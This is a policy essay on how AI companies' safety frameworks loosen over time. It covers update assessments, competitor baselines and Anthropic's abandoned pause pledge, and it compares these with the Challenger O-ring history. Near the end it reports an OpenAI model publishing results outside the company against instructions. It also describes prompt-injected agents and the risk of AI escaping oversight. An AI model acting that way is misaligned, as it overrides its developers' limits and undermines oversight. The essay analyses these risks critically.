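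If tests have found a stronger model's risks acceptable, a weaker model should seldom add a dangerous capability. OpenAI's answer is therefore reasonable about capability thresholds. But a system card also describes how a model behaves, including how often it refuses harmful requests, and a weaker model can behave worse than a stronger one. The company's argument was a better reason to shorten the assessment than to publish no system card.

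The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think involved a much larger gain. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's model reasons for longer. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time called for a further risk assessment of any version with a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that The Midas Project asked whether Google had published a new assessment. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that these supported the release.

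Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which would mean the public had spent seven days using a frontier model with no published assessment. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

If Google's account was accurate, the case shows how far a score can rise without a new base model. The usual comparison overstates the update's effect, since an earlier version of Deep Think had already scored 45.1 per cent, but the rise from there to 84.6 per cent was still large for that benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 measures puzzle-solving, so the score doesn't establish that the model had become more dangerous, but it was a good reason to check. Google may have checked, in which case its failure was in not disclosing this. Under the second condition in its April 2026 rule, the company could now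 accept that performance had risen sharply and still decide that a full assessment was unnecessary.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, and treated it as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Nobody disputed that the trigger had worked, but there was disagreement about what should follow. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment, because a model that is good at hacking could do more damage if it pursued aims of its own. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

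OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear and did require the safeguards. OpenAI's reading is also a poor basis for waiving a safeguard, because the company acknowledges that it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy.

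An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had anticipated trouble in this part of the framework. It welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

Precise numbers might not have prevented such arguments. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that within a week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent. A company aiming for the limit would be expected to score just under it, but a single result can also land there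 by chance.

### A threshold that nobody sees a model cross

The disputes so far have been about releases, which have dates, whereas the automation of AI research happens gradually inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also gives the 26 per cent figure. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the numbers need some caution, but the rise would be steep even if the error were large.

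None of Anthropic's thresholds refers to this share. Under its July 2026 policy, AI research counts as automated if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. This requires that Anthropic observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, that it be plausible that AI is largely responsible, and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

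The policy defines doubling as making two years' progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. For example, if computation and efficiency each grew threefold a year at the earlier rate, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in one year (nine times nine). The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without a significant contribution from AI.

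A simple calculation suggests how the 26 per cent might relate to this test. If the share measures working time, Claude does its part instantly and everything else takes as long as before, a project takes 74 per cent of its former time. Work then proceeds about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude would have to do half the work for the speed to double. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead and can attempt experiments that people wouldn't otherwise have time for. It could also be smaller, because people must check the results and wait for computers to run the experiments. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

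A July 2026 revision explains why METR's uncertain estimate that internal models had roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress may not meet this test, although it seems to. Suppose progress used to run at 14 points a year and would now have slowed to 7 without AI, perhaps because the easier discoveries had been made. If AI brings it back to 14, AI has doubled the pace, but the revised threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement.

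This is a coherent reason, but it makes the threshold a less useful measure of how much a company depends on its AI. A developer could hand over most of its research to AI while overall progress continued at the same pace. People would understand less of the work and find it harder to stop using the models, but this part of the test would not detect the change.

Even a real doubling in the rate of progress would take time to detect. On an index that normally rises by 14 points a year, the extra gain would be just over 1 point after one month and 3.5 points after three. Many of the scores in Epoch AI's index have uncertainties of about that size. Anthropic can act on the acceleration it expects without waiting for the data, but an expectation is easier to dispute than a measured change.

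Other developers have similar difficulties. Google's lower threshold for AI research is a substantial acceleration from historical rates, but Google gives no figure for it. OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The 2024 baseline has the advantage of staying fixed as progress speeds up, but a company that waited for several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate would be warned very late.

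In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the company had crossed its research threshold, but because it may have, the August figure is a poor guide to the situation by the end of the year.

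### Safeguards without proof

A developer can respond before it establishes that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4, which included stricter security and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but the model's knowledge in this area had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) used similar reasoning about its model Astra at the higher, Critical level.

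A developer that must prove a model is dangerous before adding safeguards may never add them, because each small gain in capability may leave the evidence just short of proof. If the developer must instead show that the model is safe enough to go without safeguards, each gain makes that harder, and enough small gains will eventually make it impossible.

Anthropic used a milder version for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Because each new model would be compared with Opus 4.5, a series of small improvements could not reset the baseline.

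Precaution is easier when the safeguards are ready and don't prevent a release. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4 with its filters on, although they blocked some harmless requests. Precaution is harder when a threshold requires a company to stop. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Companies can also apply precaution selectively. OpenAI accepted the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex despite its doubts, but it did not apply the full misalignment safeguards even though it was also unsure about the model's autonomy.

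Dario Amodei has since proposed that the law require a risk assessment before developers begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step if they found the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The requirement would apply however small the expected gain in capability. Someone would still have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Google treats all versions that rest mainly on the same foundational training run as one model, so under its definition many updates might not require a new assessment.

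## Moving baselines: judging each model against the last one

A developer that does assess an updated model still has to decide what to compare it with. Companies mostly estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. They do this because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate absolute risk, the total. It is easier to compare what people can do with and without a model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this approach sensible in general but objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

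### One model, four answers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of some catastrophe would be 80 units without AI and is 100 units today. Developers then release fifteen models, each of which raises the risk by 2 per cent over the one before. After the fifteenth, the risk is 100 × 1.02¹⁵, or about 135 units, which is about 35 per cent higher than today. The table shows the increase an assessor would report for the fifteenth model. Two of the examples of use come from frameworks that METR quotes.

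| Baseline | Example of use | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, set against a world without generative AI | 68% |
| A fixed past date | OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, set against the tools available in 2021 | 35%, if the date is the start of the series |
| The developer's previous model | The UK AI Security Institute's test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% |
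| A competitor's model | Clauses in several safety frameworks | 0%, if a rival's equally risky model is already out |

As with the triggers for a full assessment, the result depends on the baseline. If each of fifteen models were 2 per cent riskier than the last, a rule that allowed increases of up to 5 per cent would pass all of them if it compared each with the previous one, but would stop the third if it measured the total increase since the start of the series. Two companies could produce the same total increase by taking turns, each releasing a model 2 per cent riskier than the other's latest. If each change at the top of Epoch AI's index counted as a step, fifteen steps would take about two years.

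A gain in capability does not necessarily raise risk by a similar amount, and a new model with better safeguards may be safer than the one it replaces. A moving baseline can also be strict. European transport regulation uses a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. Under this rule the risk per system should never rise, but only if the tests can detect small differences. If they cannot detect a 2 per cent increase, each of the fifteen models will seem as safe as the last. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

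### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level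 of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, under which a model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that once one company releases a model that can help build a certain weapon, a second model with the same ability would not be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

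The last two cases are weaker. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools", which may include other companies' models. Six documents therefore leave room for the comparison, but that doesn't mean six companies have weakened anything.

The number of frameworks had not grown by December 2025, when METR listed the same organisations except Shanghai AI Lab. Nobody appears to have published a full count since. Anthropic has replaced its clause, but competitors matter even more in its current policy.

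### What a company has to get right

Before a company lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it has to make three judgements correctly:

1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. What a rival publishes may be incomplete, rely on different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities.
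2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tries out the model won't see all of them. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues find that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. The company has to decide what counts as "meaningful", and then which safeguards it could reduce and by how much.

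The frameworks don't explain how companies would make these judgements, and the likely errors favour the company making them. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards gains a reason to spend less on its own safeguards. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models at least once.

### Which risks add up

The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. A terrorist needs only one model, and will presumably choose the one with the weakest safeguards. If a model with weak safeguards is already available, another company's stricter safeguards may achieve little. Stricter safeguards also take time and money and may block harmless requests. Customers could leave for the less careful company, which would make matters worse.

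Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive, but it depends on three conditions. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since different models have different strengths.

Another invented example shows how much the first condition matters. An attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time with company A's model and 40 per cent of the time with company B's. If every attacker uses B's model, A can let its figure rise to 30 per cent without affecting the overall success rate. But if a quarter of attackers know only A's model and the rest use B's, the same change raises the overall success rate from 32.5 to 37.5 per cent, even though A's safeguards are still stronger than B's.

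In accidents, unlike deliberate misuse, nobody is looking for the model with the weakest protections. People who receive dangerous health advice, or whose chatbot encourages a delusion, are mostly using whichever product they happen to have. If a second company weakens its protections against such failures, it exposes its own users too, and the harm to them adds to the harm to the first company's users.

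The case for matching a rival is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's oversight. If each model independently carries a 1 per cent chance of such an event, two models together carry almost 2 per cent and six almost 6 per cent. The total would be lower if the same flaw caused all the failures, and could be higher if escaped systems worked together, for instance by exchanging code.

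### A sudden drop or a slow build-up

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could erode standards. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. In what they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, several companies each accept a small increase in risk. Each increase looks reasonable on its own, but nobody notices the total. A sudden drop in standards would probably provoke a public reaction sooner, although researchers or journalists might also notice a slow build-up of risk, particularly after an accident.

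The brief does not measure either effect. It analyses what the frameworks permit, but does not compare companies' safeguards before and after the clauses appeared. GovAI's policy briefs also do not go through formal peer review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares the concern and had already warned of "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that inconsistent baselines may create a false sense of safety, but it bases this partly on the GovAI brief, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

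OpenAI's clause contains protections against a race to the bottom. The company must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. These conditions would keep OpenAI from falling to a rival's level, but it could still weaken its safeguards each time the rival did. OpenAI itself also decides whether it has met the conditions.

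No company appears to have announced that it has used such a clause. For OpenAI, this is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, since its own rule requires public notice of any adjustment. The evidence is weaker for companies such as Meta and Amazon, which make any comparison with other models while deciding whether a new model has reached a threshold. Outsiders would see only the conclusion that it had not.

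Regulators have not settled whether such comparisons are acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the European code of practice seems to let a company consider open models when deciding how well to secure its own, but is less clear about other safeguards. Such comparisons would sound odd in most industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do find a parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already study may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict official supervision.

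A company that lowers its safeguards may also take a legal risk. Once it has recognised a danger and guarded against it, it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

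### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also change the rule and then judge its conduct against the new version. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

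Anthropic has revised the policy many times since. The table lists selected changes from its changelog, omitting the changes to testing intervals and buffers already described.

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | An early level of autonomy leads to more tests, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | New threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development |
| Mar 2025 | No duty to design tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes |
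| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| Feb 2026 | No unconditional commitment to pause | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| Apr 2026 | – | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review |
| Jul 2026 | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Company must disclose every redaction in the public version |

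Most of these revisions were small, and they went in both directions. The May 2025 revision stands out because it took effect eight days before Anthropic activated the security standard in question for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by an employee. This reason is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if the company had made the change well before it had to meet the standard.

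Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic gave three reasons for it:

- Tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological risk, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade them to act, and this had mostly not happened.
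- No single company might be able to meet the requirements at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These rested on an argument about marginal risk. In the April 2026 version, Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company also referred to "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

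The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival crossed a threshold. But if no company could build the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to stop even if no rival was misbehaving. The RAND example therefore explains the rewrite better than competition does. Anthropic says it could instead have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

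### What replaced it

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits the company to delay development in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

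Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, but it is no longer required to pause in those cases.

The policy also sets rules for arguments based on marginal risk. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and defends going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the board's members. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, though the decision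 is still made within Anthropic's own governance.

Many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some said no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and others asked why any company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the policy had always allowed revision and had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

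Both sides may be right. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, so changing it did not violate its terms. But outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company is free to withdraw when it becomes too demanding, because that is when they would most need it.

The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the abandoned commitment among his reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Zvi reports that Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including very strict filters on biology and a delay to Mythos. Those decisions are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved so far, but they don't address Calvin's point about what it is obliged to do in future.

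In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks after raising its safety requirements, so it can still slow down without the old pledge. It also has public safety research goals, which it describes as non-binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The page keeps the original wording and target date of each goal the company completes or substantially changes, so readers can check whether a goal has moved.

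The end of the pause commitment was a substantial and public change. Anthropic announced it, newspapers reported it at once and critics objected. But nobody outside the company had the power to reverse it, so in this case making the change visible was not enough to bring a response.

Google DeepMind moved partly in the opposite direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a weaker statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

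### Keeping track of the total

A fixed baseline would reveal slow growth most directly. For example, an assessor might compare every new model with those available in 2023. OpenAI already uses a fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, so fifteen small gains since then would be counted together. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen (2025) distinguish the possible baselines in a workshop paper, which Ziosi and colleagues cite for the warning that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in absolute risk.

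Fixed baselines have drawbacks. Each year it gets harder to know what people could have done with the tools of 2021, and a control group in an experiment would have to give up software that everyone now uses. A threshold with a fixed baseline also can't distinguish between later models once they all exceed it. And OpenAI's baseline determines only when safeguards are due, so the competitor clause can still change how strong they have to be.

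Some industries limit absolute risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In the invented example, a limit of 120 units would stop the series at the tenth model, however little risk that model added.

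These industrial limits apply to each hour of flight or each plant, so they don't quite limit the total. If airlines fly twice as many hours at the same standard, they can expect twice as many accidents. A similar limit for each AI model would allow total risk to grow with the number of models and users. A limit on total risk would have to cover all developers together, and someone would have to divide it among them. Regulators would also need much better probability estimates than are available now. Developers use capability thresholds instead, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these leave out much of what determines actual harm, such as who is trying to misuse a model.

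No single company can add up the risks of all the others, so an outside body would have to do it. Williams and colleagues think a slow build-up is especially plausible without such a body. The body would need information about internal models as well as released ones, including models from countries that might refuse to cooperate. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge each developer's argument that its systems are safe. Mathur reports that Amodei also wants the law to require independent testing and to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors.

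Judging developers one at a time would not be enough, even if every judgement were sound. The outside body would have to compare the total risk across developers with a limit governments had agreed beforehand, and would need the authority to refuse a model because of the risk earlier models had already added.

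## Normalisation of deviance: when repeated warnings become acceptable

A safety standard can also weaken without any change to its wording. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An organisation departs from its own standard, nothing goes wrong, and its staff come to see the departure as acceptable. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. If the same process is at work in AI companies, a run of harmless failures by their AI agents is likely to make staff less concerned about the next one.

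### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were made of stacked steel segments. At each joint, putty was supposed to keep burning gas away from two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also had a written rule from 1977 requiring such systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could lose one part and still end its mission safely.

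The first warning came in a 1977 test, before any shuttle had flown. The joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same. The table lists the main warnings that followed in flight and in further tests.

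| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 1981 | Hot gas erodes a primary ring by 0.053 inches, the first damage in flight | Nobody reports it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| Dec 1982 | Marshall accepts that the backup ring may not work | NASA waives the fail-safe rule in March 1983 |
| Feb 1984 | Gas erodes rings in two joints on one flight | NASA accepts that some erosion may occur on the next flight |
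| Jan 1985 | Gas gets past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| Apr 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint loses 0.171 inches and never seals | Marshall imposes a launch constraint, then waives it for six flights in a row |

The standard changed most clearly in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. This gave NASA a margin of about 5 per cent on a kind of damage that its design did not allow for. In February 1985, managers at a top-level review still justified the next flight partly by the second ring, more than two years after Marshall had formally stopped treating it as a reliable backup.

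The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum. Marshall blamed a leak test that had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty ring, and raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in two stages, the share of flights with damage or leaks at the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect but wanted to be sure each joint passed its leak test.

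On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which they had flown. On a conference call, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

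Lund later told the Presidential Commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that evening. Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but this time its engineers were trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Anthropic placed the burden on showing safety when it protected Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The people on the call compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty launches at 66°F or above.

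The shuttle's record of safe returns was much weaker evidence. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". Challenger's last flight was the programme's twenty-fifth. Even if every flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance that the first twenty-four would all succeed was 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

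In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake but not misconduct, contrary to the usual account that managers under pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives. She describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched. Each time, they judged new damage by what they had accepted in the previous cycle. In Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

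On this account, the people involved were conforming to the norms of their workplace. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises Vaughan as finding that no rules were broken. That is hard to accept in full, because NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Presidential Commission found that it had not done so. Marshall also failed to enter the first erosion in the system it used to track other anomalies. Vaughan's defenders could reply that people who believe a problem is under control see little reason to report it. But the theory becomes difficult to test if following the rules and breaking them both count as support for it.

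Pressure from above is the main rival to Vaughan's explanation. Boisjoly testified that he thought management was under a lot of pressure to launch, though the senior manager who told Lund to change hats said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's conclusion that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. Pressure may well explain why Thiokol changed its advice in half an hour, but Vaughan's account better explains why NASA had been flying with damaged rings for years, including when no one was arguing about a launch the next morning.

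Not everyone at NASA and Thiokol came to see the damage as normal. Ray objected from the start. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, and another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that engineers still opposed the launch, and it thought they would very probably have delayed it if they had known all the facts. The commission also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the telephone conference.

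These facts limit Vaughan's claim more than they refute it. In a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, she writes about the culture of a work group made up of the managers and engineers closest to the boosters. Even Boisjoly testified that some test results had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Normalisation can happen without everyone's agreement, as long as the people who decide whether to continue come to accept the damage.

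### A test with three parts

Vaughan's concept can be turned into a test. An organisation has normalised deviance if:

1. it had a safety standard of its own, written or clearly understood;
2. it knew of repeated departures from that standard that did not end in disaster;
3. it then redefined what was acceptable, openly or in practice, because of that experience.

The second part requires knowledge because people can't draw comfort from a failure they never noticed. The Challenger case meets all three parts. NASA expected undamaged O-rings and required a fail-safe joint, kept flying despite repeated damage, and came to treat that damage as an ordinary flight risk.

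Normalisation of deviance differs from deliberate rule-breaking, in which the offender still recognises the rule. An engineer who forges an inspection record knows that the inspection should have taken place. NASA's managers, by contrast, signed their waivers under their own names, and most seem to have believed that the joints were safe enough.

Normalisation is harder to distinguish from a justified change of standard. Organisations should relax a rule when they learn that it is stricter than safety requires. But they need evidence about the danger itself, and a run of good luck is not enough. NASA had some evidence of this kind, because it had deliberately cut material from O-rings and shown that they still sealed. Its case became much weaker in 1985, when a ring lost far more material than the calculated maximum and NASA changed its explanation but kept flying. An organisation can guard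 against normalisation by stating beforehand which result would make it stop.

Slow legislation is not normalisation of deviance, because a parliament that has never passed an AI safety law has no standard of its own to relax. Its delay may be dangerous, but that is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

### Firms that trust their agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies were normalising deviance by trusting AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Willison (2025) endorses the argument and quotes its main steps in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, particularly when an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Companies nevertheless let model outputs trigger consequential actions. This usually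 goes well, so they lower their guard or stop having a person check, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for NASA's shuttles. Every shuttle launch tested the O-rings, but a badly protected agent may run for months before anyone attacks it. An attacker can also wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

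Whether a company meets the test depends on what it did before. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve every payment its agent proposes, then drops the requirement after six months without an incident. The bank would meet all three parts of the test, unless it had also found good evidence that the agent could resist attack. A start-up that never required approval may be taking a bigger risk than the bank, but it has not relaxed a standard. Rehberger could answer that the standard belongs to the security profession, which has long taught programmers not to trust unchecked input. In that case the deviance would be the whole industry's, and the claim would require evidence that companies once followed the principle and then gave it up.

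The passages Willison quotes describe a general pattern and do not document such a change at a named company. Rehberger's mechanism is plausible, and his argument is best read as a prediction that a company will become less cautious after months without a serious incident. Willison worried that nobody would care about these weaknesses until they caused headline-grabbing harm. Several incidents in 2026 came close to causing harm on that scale.

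### Agents that reached real systems

In these incidents, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. An agent ignoring a restriction is a warning, as the eroded O-ring was. Whether deviance became normal depends on what the staff did once they knew about the warning.

The clearest account of such a response concerns the OpenAI model that, against instructions, published some of its results outside the company. OpenAI paused access, then gave users more visibility into the model's work and more control over it before restoring access to a limited group. The company had a standard and tightened its safeguards after the model departed from it, so the case does not meet the third part of the test. Normalisation could still begin if OpenAI came to judge the next model against the remaining misconduct, which it judged minor, instead of against the original instructions.

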